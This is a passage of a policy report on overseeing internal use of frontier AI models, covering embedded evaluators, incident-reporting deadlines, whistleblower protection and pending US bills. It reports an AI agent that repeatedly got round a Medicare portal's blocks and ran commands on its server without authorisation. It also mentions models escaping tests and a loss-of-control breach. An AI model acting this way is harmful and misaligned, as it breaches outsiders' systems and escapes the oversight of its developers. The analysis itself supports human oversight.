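| What may they publish? | Detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow redactions | Reports with redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |
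| Where do serious concerns go? | A senior safety employee, then the board; eventually also the government | For Transluce, OpenAI's executives and a committee of its foundation's board |

The agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no evaluator can read OpenAI's Slack, where employees talk to each other. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI answers that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that nobody has yet set standards for this work, and that it expects to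 deepen its relationships with evaluators.

Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. This right is a useful minimum for any contract because it lets readers see where the gaps are, though they can't tell whether the missing information concerns a trade secret or a serious fault.

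Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This omission matters more than the missing Slack access. Checking compliance would be one of an official inspector's main tasks, and California's law could penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, if anyone found out.

The other omission is that Transluce can't publish its results for internal-only models. It will have access to at least one such model, and its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above the managers will read them. But the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has released, which other researchers can already test to some extent. This restriction removes much of the public value of having an evaluator inside the company to examine internal deployment.

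### Evaluators compared with officials

Transluce has published the clearest terms of the four, so it makes the best comparison with the two kinds of official.

| | NRC resident inspector | Bank supervision team | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The operator, through fees to the NRC | The bank, through fees to the regulator | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
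| Who may refuse access? | Nobody, if the inspector follows security and safety rules | In general, nobody | OpenAI, though Transluce may report the refusal |
| Who may publish? | The NRC, which publishes most inspection reports | The regulator, which keeps most findings secret | Transluce, after redactions and only about released models |
| Who may order a change? | The NRC | The regulator | Nobody outside OpenAI |
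| What if the company ends the arrangement? | It can't, unless it gives up its licence | It can't, though it may be able to change regulator | The work stops, and no American law now in force requires a replacement |

Transluce avoids a financial conflict of interest by accepting no payment from OpenAI. Others pay for its work instead, but donations may not be enough to fund permanent teams at every developer. A levy collected by the government would be a steadier source. The government, or a body that the companies don't control, would also have to assign the evaluators. Otherwise, developers could pick the most agreeable one, as Countrywide did.

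Evaluators could improve on bank supervisors by publishing their findings. Silicon Valley Bank's customers had no way of knowing about its 31 open supervisory findings. Supervisors keep such findings secret because news of a bank's weakness can start a run on it, and a report on an AI company could likewise reveal a security hole before the company has fixed it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's own principles for assessments allow time for repairs before publication. That delay is reasonable if it is short and fixed. Evaluators who can't order changes have little influence except through publication, so a company that controls their reports can block most of what they could achieve.

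Officials could also use an evaluator's findings, but OpenAI's agreement with Transluce includes no way to pass them to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues want one for the most serious cases, though they accept that companies may resist it while the arrangements are voluntary. Without it, governments depend on lawsuits after an incident. California sued OpenAI the same week the agreement was announced, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

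The last row of the table is the hardest to fix by contract. A company is most likely to end an arrangement when the evaluators have found something that would cost it money, and a short pilot can just expire. Under Wills's proposal, a developer that refused supervision would have to stop the activity the law covers, such as training a model above a computing threshold. To regulate internal deployment, the law would also have to cover possessing and using a model. Otherwise, a developer could finish training, dismiss the supervisors and keep the model running.

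## Reporting accidents, near misses and concerns

An evaluator with a six-week contract will miss most of what happens at an AI company in a year, and even a resident inspector can't watch every AI agent. Regulators in other industries face similar limits, so they also rely on people to report what went wrong. Their rules differ on which events they cover, when the time limit for reporting starts and who receives the report.

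### Nuclear plants report within hours

An American nuclear operator must notify the NRC of certain types of event, whether or not anyone got hurt. Under eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, it has one hour after declaring an emergency. Lesser events have these deadlines:

- one hour, if staff depart from the plant's technical specifications to protect the public;
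- four hours, if the specifications force a shutdown, an automatic system shuts down a running reactor, or the operator plans a news release about a safety matter;
- eight hours, if an event seriously weakens a safety barrier or "could have prevented" a safety system from doing its job.

The last category includes near misses. If staff discover that a fault would have stopped the emergency cooling from working, they must report it even though nobody needed the cooling. They don't have to report one broken pump if a spare in the same system was ready to do the work.

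Operators also don't have to report a safety system that starts as part of a planned test, but they do have to report one that starts unexpectedly during the test. This distinction would suit AI. A developer wouldn't have to report a model for hacking its assigned target during a test, but would have to report it for hacking another company. The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for "structured testing" could exempt both cases.

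The time allowed for reporting officially starts at the event, although an operator can't report a hidden fault before finding it. The first call can be incomplete, but the operator must then immediately pass on the results of its checks and anything about the plant's behaviour that it doesn't understand.

The plant's operator must then send a written report within 60 days of discovering the event. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires the report to cover causes, safety consequences, similar past events at the plant and plans to prevent a recurrence. The operator must also report any single cause that disables equipment in several safety systems. An AI version of this rule could cover a flaw shared by thousands of copies of one model.

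The number of reports is manageable. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* gives an official estimate of 563 event notifications a year from all types of nuclear licensee, each taking about half an hour.

The NRC still wants to require fewer notifications. Its undated draft *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* proposes dropping six types, including the one for lost safety functions, on the grounds that they don't need prompt action or the agency can track them in other ways. It estimates net savings of $8.1 million over the remaining life of the country's reactors, or less than $6,000 per reactor per year. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists an update to these requirements among the changes the NRC proposed in September.

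The NRC can more easily give up some phone reports because it has inspectors at every plant. An AI regulator without inspectors would need such reports more.

### Drug trials report what happens to patients

A drug company has to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction within seven days of receiving the information. It has to report other serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days of deciding that the information qualifies. The 15-day rule also covers animal and laboratory results that suggest a significant risk to people, so a company may have to report even when nobody has been hurt. But it normally wouldn't have to send one of these reports if a nurse gave a patient the wrong dose and the patient wasn't harmed.

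Doctors who run the trial must immediately tell the company about serious events. The company must also send its reports to every other doctor testing the drug. AI developers could benefit from warning each other in the same way, since several have had models escape from badly configured tests.

The main weakness is that companies report too much. The FDA's cancer office received more than 17,000 of these reports a year between 2006 and 2014. It audited 160 reports and found only 22 informative. A single bad reaction in a sick patient often doesn't show whether the drug caused it, and a company that fears a penalty has little reason to withhold a doubtful report.

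### Pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned only its own pilots.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, has collected the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports. NASA's staff remove the names and other identifying details, warn the FAA about urgent dangers and put many of the reports in a public database.

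The FAA won't fine a person or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if they reported it to NASA within ten days, though it can still record that they broke the rule. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or people who had already broken the rules in the previous five years.

| | Nuclear plants | Drug trials | NASA's aviation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | The operator | The company running the trial | Individuals, voluntarily |
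| Does an event with no injury count? | Yes | Sometimes | Yes; most reports are of this kind |
| Reports a year | About 563, including other nuclear licensees | More than 17,000 to the cancer office alone | Roughly 100,000 |
| What does it collect that the others miss? | Failures of safety equipment that nobody has yet needed | Rare harms that show up only across many hospitals | Mistakes known only to the person who made them |

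AI developers would need to report all three kinds of information. A monitor that stopped working is like the failed safety equipment, and a strange behaviour seen once in each of several projects is like a rare side effect. An engineer who gave an agent the wrong password and quietly took it back is like the pilot.

### When the AI deadlines start

State AI laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents". California gives developers 15 days from discovery, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York gives them 72 hours, according to Kwon and Casper. National Law Review reports that Illinois also allows 72 hours, counted from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, so developers there can't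 wait until they are certain.

| | Deadline | What starts the clock | Does an event with no injury count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | Rarely |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | The developer's knowledge of the incident | Rarely |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk | Reasonable belief | Rarely |
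| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Awareness that the model was involved | Sometimes, but this is open to dispute |

Most near misses would fall outside the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. An incident that injures no one counts only if it causes catastrophic damage or involves a model deceiving its developer. California's report form does at least include a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

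The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". It defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI *system* that lead to one of the following:

- death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

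This definition fits the duty badly, because the duty falls on providers of *models*. It also doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, whereas the Code of Practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious one. A developer could argue that a voluntary code can't widen the Act, so a breach that caused none of the listed harms wouldn't count. The obvious answer is that the developer signed the Code. Either way, the definition leaves out near misses, in which a model could have done great damage but didn't.

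### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI's researchers had an internal model look into public spending on medicines. A website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, repeatedly blocked an agent, which found ways around the blocks. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password.

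The agent reached non-public files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the site held no sensitive information, and OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

The dates below come mainly from Bot Mutiny and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents released by the Australian government.

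| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI found and logged the activity while reviewing older runs after the Hugging Face breach | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
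| 15 September | The agency told Australia's cyber intelligence service | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency first asked OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 24 September | Albanese announced the breach | 98 |

OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared early findings sooner. It later told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The nuclear rule deals with this problem by requiring a short notice first and an explanation later.

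The next table applies each deadline to the Medicare case, assuming that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August. The nuclear, drug and aviation rows show the deadlines that would apply if AI had similar rules.

| Rule | Latest date for the first report | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, eight hours | 12 August, counting from discovery | Probably, if AI law treated a model's limits as a safety barrier |
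| Illinois and New York, 72 hours | 15 August | No; neither law was in force, and nobody was injured |
| EU Code, five days | 17 August | Doubtful; the victim was outside the EU and the breach may not have been serious enough |
| NASA, ten days | 22 August | Reporting would have been voluntary, with no protection if the intrusion was a crime |
| Drug trials, 15 days | 27 August | No; there was no serious injury |
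| California, 15 days | 27 August | Almost certainly not; nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion |

None of the AI laws would clearly have required a report. Even if one had, the report would have gone to an office in California, New York, Illinois or Brussels, and the law wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell Australia. In a nuclear emergency, the operator notifies state and local authorities first and the NRC immediately afterwards. An AI law should similarly require the developer to warn the victim directly.

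The victim also has to be ready to receive the warning. Services Australia checked its inbox once a day and took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details. Nuclear operators have a dedicated line to an NRC operations centre.

### A duty to look

A 72-hour deadline would have brought the warning forward by 26 days, from 10 September to 15 August. But 55 of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI discovered the breach, so even an immediate call to Australia would have come almost eight weeks late.

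A deadline that starts at discovery can reward a company for not looking for incidents. A developer that rarely reads its logs will find few incidents to report and can still meet every deadline. The nuclear and drug rules work better because other rules make discovery likely. Licensed staff watch the reactor's controls at all times, and doctors must tell the drug company immediately when a patient becomes seriously ill.

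Reporting deadlines in an AI law would achieve little without a comparable duty to monitor models. For instance, the law could require developers to check any agent with internet access for unauthorised activity within 24 hours. If such a check had succeeded, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have led to a warning by 22 June, 80 days earlier than the real one. The reporting period could also start when a reasonable check would have revealed the incident, so that a developer couldn't gain time by skipping the check.

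This would depend on the monitoring being good enough. A monitor could look for signs like the agent's repeated attempts to get past the blocks, but agents doing web research run into harmless blocks all the time. A regulator could test the monitoring by staging a fake intrusion and seeing how long the developer took to notice.

Ax Sharma of Manifold Security, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026), thought the main lesson was that both OpenAI and the government were slow to detect the breach. He recommended monitoring what agents do while they run. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation will examine why government systems didn't detect the breach.

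OpenAI's voluntary system leaves the timing to OpenAI. On 16 September, six days after emailing Australia, it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware, cases affecting an outsider go on a "Slow Track", and OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of them as soon as possible. There are good reasons to delay publication until the victim has fixed the security hole, but they don't justify a delay in telling the victim.

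### Protecting employees who report

When a company doesn't report an incident, an employee may be the only other person who knows about it. Section 50.7 of the American nuclear regulations protects anyone who works for an operator or its contractors and reports a possible violation to their employer or the NRC, refuses to take part in one, or gives evidence. The operator may not use a contract or settlement to stop them.

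An employee who is punished for reporting a concern can complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days and may get their job and lost pay back. The NRC can separately fine the operator or act against its licence. People use the NRC's system for raising concerns, and the agency's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report* counts between 170 and 270 allegations about reactors, nuclear materials and their suppliers each year from 2020 to 2024.

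California's AI law, SB 53, protects fewer people, because most of its safeguards cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. If the company retaliates, they can sue, and a court can order it to stop while the case continues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

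Suppose an engineer who worked on coding tools had found the Medicare breach in OpenAI's logs in July and told the Australian government. SB 53 would probably not have protected her, because risk wasn't part of her job, the breach was far short of a catastrophe, and the law doesn't protect reports to foreign governments. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees who report illegal conduct to the authorities, but it is less useful when a company has done something dangerous that no law forbids.

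SB 53 also doesn't list private evaluators among the recipients of protected reports, a gap that matters more now that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers. The nuclear rule would be a better model for AI, since anyone with access to the logs could be the one to notice an escaped agent.

### Should reports stay confidential?

Confidential reporting reveals mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. A pilot who misreads a chart and corrects the error in time may be the only person who knows about it, and would risk their licence by telling the FAA. An AI engineer who briefly gave an agent too much access is in a similar position, but the likely penalty comes from their employer. A confidential reporting system for AI companies would therefore need to protect engineers from dismissal as well as fines.

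A reasonable objection to confidential reports is that the public can't tell whether a company is becoming safer or whether the regulator is doing anything about the dangers. California keeps its incident reports out of public records, although from 2027 its emergency office must publish an anonymized yearly summary.

NASA partly answers the objection by publishing reports without names, but anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. A report about an agent that got into an Australian health website would identify OpenAI to anyone who followed the news.

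It would be sensible to treat near misses inside a company differently from incidents that affect outsiders. Engineers could report near misses to a body with no power to punish them, which would publish the patterns it found across all developers. A developer whose model got into someone else's computers would have to tell the victim and the regulator, and then tell the public once the vulnerability was fixed. NASA's system has a similar boundary, since it protects pilots after a near miss but not after an accident.

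## Putting the parts together for one AI model

A developer that had to follow all these borrowed rules would need to know which comes first, how long each step takes and who settles disagreements. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, offers some answers in its blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). The law would cover companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would count internal use as deployment, so a model that stays in-house would have to meet the same safety standards as one on sale.

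The blueprint sets few deadlines, but ARI suggests some in *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of a year at a company named Unicorn AI:

- The company gives 45 days' notice before it first uses a new model internally.
- Government specialists have 30 days to test the model.
- The company has seven days to answer their findings.
- It has four business days to report a material change in how far AI automates its research.
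- A resident team of 10 to 12 federal examiners works at the company.

Nobody has tried this timetable, and ARI offers it only as an illustration. The timetable also leaves out two useful parts: a containment licence to cover dangerous tests before internal deployment, and gradual first use. Without gradual first use, a model that passes its tests could go to every employee at once.

### From the end of training to daily use

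Suppose a developer finishes training a model for its staff to use in writing software and running experiments. The table combines ARI's deadlines with the missing parts and counts days from the end of training. The dates that don't come from ARI are only examples.

| Day | Step | Decision | Who takes it | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Containment licence | Can the site hold the model securely? | The regulator | The developer uses the stricter containment until it can justify less |
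| 0 | Notice | When will staff start using the model, and for what? | The developer | The 45 days don't start until the notice is complete |
| 5 to 35 | Outside test | Has the model crossed a danger threshold? | Government testers | The model stays out of use while the two sides exchange answers |
| 45, or 56 after a dispute | Limited first use | Who may use the model, and what can it reach? | The developer proposes limits and the regulator accepts or tightens them | The tighter limits apply |
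| From first use | Change control | Does a change need approval? | The developer, unless the change could weaken a barrier or create a new type of accident | The model keeps its old permissions |
| Throughout | Standing inspection | Is the developer keeping its promises? | The resident team | The developer can appeal, but restrictions stay in force meanwhile |
| 150 | Incident report | Did something reportable happen? | The developer, as soon as it has reason to think so | It reports first and argues later |

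The developer gets its containment licence before training begins, much as a laboratory registers before it receives a virus. When training ends, the developer adds the model to its inventory. Researchers can study the model on an isolated network straight away, because the outside test is required only before the model does real work.

On day 0 the developer tells the resident team that it wants staff to start using the model on day 45. In ARI's scenario, the team has already known about the model for months. On day 5 a separate group of government specialists gets access. Each specialist tests for one kind of risk, such as hacking, at every developer, and so can compare models across companies, which no single company could do. They use their own tools to test the version without safeguards, and the developer's staff stay out of the room.

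In ARI's scenario, the testers then find that the model is better at hacking than the company's own tests showed. It has crossed a threshold in the company's published safety framework. The company thinks its existing safeguards are enough, and the testers disagree. If their letter arrives on day 35, the company must answer by day 42 with a plan for further tests and stronger safeguards.

ARI sets no deadline for the government's reply, saying only that the exchange takes a few weeks. This is a gap in its timetable, since ARI itself warns that a check without a time limit amounts to an indefinite hold. A 14-day limit would make the reply due on day 56. If the regulator missed that deadline, the model should stay out of use, as a drug does during a clinical hold, but the case should go automatically to a more senior official.

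The regulator accepts the plan on day 56, and 50 engineers start using the model, which has no internet access. A month later, after reviewing the logs, the developer extends access to a whole department. The developer only has to notify the regulator of this step, but it needs consent before it connects the model to the internet.

Around day 100 the developer trains a slightly better version of the model. The developer can switch to it without asking the regulator, because it has the same permissions and passes the tests the regulator has approved. Then the developer wants the model to run much of the company's safety testing, with less human review. In the scenario, Unicorn AI makes a similar change and reports it within four business days. This keeps the government informed, but only after the change. A rule modelled on nuclear change control would require approval first, because the change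 removes a human check. ARI's four-day reporting duty also covers only the automation of AI research, so it might not apply if the model were given wider internet access.

The resident team checks whether people still review as much of the model's work as the developer claims. In ARI's scenario, the company reports every quarter on the share of its research done by AI, and the examiners file their own estimates. A large difference between the two would be a reason to look more closely.

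On day 150, an agent uses an approved address to get into another company's server. Staff cut the connection. The same day, they warn the server's owner and send the regulator a short notice, with a full account to follow. If the developer wants to argue that the agent did no harm, it can do so after sending the notice. All the developer's agents stay offline until the regulator accepts the fix, though engineers can keep using the model for work that doesn't need the internet.

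### Is 45 days too long?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the median lead in capability lasted about seven weeks. ARI's notice period would take up 45 of those 49 days. With the dispute in the example, the wait would be eight weeks, so a rival could overtake the model before anyone had used it for real work.

This is only a rough measure. A company's lead in capability differs from the benefit it gets from using its own model, which can continue after a rival catches up. Competitors under the same law would also have to wait. Developers already spend time testing new models, and some of that testing could happen during the 45 days.

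Even so, a six-week wait for every major model is a serious drawback, and a regulator could shorten it by starting the tests earlier. If testers spent 20 of their 30 days on an unfinished version of the model, they might need only 10 more days with the final one. The wait after training could then fall to about two weeks. Testers would have to repeat their most important tests on the final model, since a model can gain abilities late in training. The regulator could also allow offline work sooner and keep the full wait for internet access.

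Developers already face government delays with no timetable, and a fixed period of 45 days would at least let them plan. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, forcing the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions.

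### Who should run it?

One option is a federal agency. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) favours strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, as the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. ARI would also put the government in charge, though it leaves open whether one agency or several should do the work. At first, federal staff would conduct every examination. Private evaluators could later check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only the government would judge whether a framework is good enough.

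Another option is an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Brokers must belong to FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them under SEC supervision. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version on 14 July 2026. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Thomas writes that the body in the Bessent plan would report to the SEC.

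Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes Hassabis's proposal, under which developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Timing tied to release doesn't suit a model the company never plans to release. Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA-style body in April, would require models used only internally to pass safety evaluations too.

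Because the companies would help to write their own rules, they could capture the body that regulates them. Thomas would give independent members a majority on its board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. He argues that a president would find such a board harder to control than an agency, now that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. But a developer could appeal against a decision to the board, then to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. If the developer could keep using the model during the appeals, the model might be obsolete before the decision took effect.

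The remaining option is for states to license private auditors. California has passed one law that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of AI auditors.

| | Federal agency | Industry-funded body | State regulator with private auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks internal models? | Government staff | The body's own staff | Auditors with a state licence |
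| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The industry, perhaps through a charge on computing power | Developers, through auditors' fees |
| Main advantage | It can use secret intelligence and order a company to stop | It can pay enough to hire AI engineers | It could start soonest |
| Main weakness | Government salaries are low | Developers influence the rules | Congress could override it |

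A federal agency seems the best choice to regulate internal deployment, mainly because the hardest decisions are whether to grant a containment licence and whether to keep a model out of use. A company has a lot of money at stake in both, so the people who decide shouldn't depend on its goodwill. Thomas thinks the SEC lacks the expertise and security clearances to test models for cyber or biological threats, which is a good reason not to copy FINRA's arrangement exactly. An agency could still charge the industry for the cost of inspection, which is the best feature of that arrangement.

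### What the pending bills would do

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted together. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers internal use in several ways:

- Large developers must explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.
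- The largest must hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether their safeguards are adequate, including for internal use. It must report at least every six months.
- All frontier developers must report a "loss of control" of a model within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define the term, but it would fit the Hugging Face breach better than the state laws' definitions do.
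- The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict internal use that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The last power, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, would apply to a developer that sells nothing. An order would normally also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's weights or output, so a company couldn't escape it by training the model further. But the bill doesn't require notice or a test before internal use begins. In the example, the first outside report on the model might arrive months after 50 engineers had started using it.

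The bill also protects licensed verification organisations from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. ARI strongly opposes such immunity where the public relies on private evaluators' work. ARI has the better argument, since evaluators who face no penalty for carelessness have less reason to be thorough.

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would regularly review large developers and report certain imminent risks to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The government could seek to halt a model's "release or use", presumably including use by the developer's own staff.

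California's recommendations go further in some respects. Governor Newsom released them on 18 November 2026. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they call for independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Under CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, developers would have to:

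- disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development;
- demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency;
- report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

Whoever drafts the law should define "deployment" to include internal use, which California's present definition leaves out.

All these proposals include an emergency power to stop a model, but they differ on when a judge becomes involved.

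| Proposal | Who orders the halt? | When does a court review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before the halt |
| ARI's blueprint | A senior federal official | The order lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | Generally only after a final order; a provisional one can last up to 45 days |
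| California | State officials | After the halt, if the developer challenges it |

Anthropic's version protects companies best against a mistaken or political order, but agents could do a lot of damage while government lawyers prepared their case. The FRONTIER Act lets the government act first but makes a developer wait a long time for a judge, although it offers a hearing within the department, with a decision due within 30 days of the request. ARI's version seems the best compromise, because officials can act immediately but must then justify the order within days.

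### Prospects in 2027

California may act first. Newsom's administration has drafted legislation that he wants lawmakers to pass within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January if the work is unfinished (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature passes legislation.

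Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Rep. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement and override only weaker state laws, whereas the original would block state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that provision.

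Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress sits in January will have to start again. The Democrats will still be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes. A law on reporting and outside audits therefore seems more likely than one that requires permission before internal use, because it already has some support from both parties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes the Democratic representative Sam Liccardo, who thinks disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both support them.

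### Cost, secrecy, staff and foreign rivals

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a resident team of 12 would cost each developer $12 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's top category starts at $10 billion of AI spending over three years, or about $3.3 billion a year, and the team would add less than 0.4% to that. The smallest company covered by ARI's blueprint might spend only $100 million a year on training, and the team would add 12%. A full resident team therefore makes sense only at the largest developers, and smaller ones could share a team.

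Companies also worry about their secrets, which hackers could try to steal from the regulator. Giving testers access on the developer's own machines would reduce this risk. ARI's blueprint would keep the filings on research automation confidential and exempt them from freedom of information requests.

ARI arguably protects secrets too well. In its scenario, the public never learns that the company and the government disagreed about a dangerous model. A regulator could instead publish a short account of each dispute once the company has fixed the problem.

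Such a system would also need many experts. Unicorn AI is the 12th company in ARI's imagined system, so the resident teams alone would need 120 to 144 people, about as many as the Federal Reserve had at the eight largest banks in 2014. The regulator would need more specialists to test the models. ARI suggests hiring them through a national laboratory, which can pay more than most of the government, and having each specialist work with all the developers. Private auditors could add capacity, but their independence is also a concern. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. California's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

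The strongest political argument against such rules is competition with China. Liccardo says it is the objection he hears, and he wants American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety measures and tests. Thomas would stop American cloud companies from offering foreign models that haven't met American standards. That would protect American developers from unequal rules in their home market, but it wouldn't slow a Chinese company that used its best model internally. Over time, countries could test their own companies' models and recognise each other's approvals, as Google has proposed.

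Until then, American developers would lose some time to foreign rivals that didn't have to wait. They would lose the most if every small update had to wait, so change control matters a great deal to the timetable. But a foreign rival that stole a model's weights would gain overnight what the developer had achieved. A containment licence makes that theft harder, so at least one part of the procedure would help American companies keep their lead.
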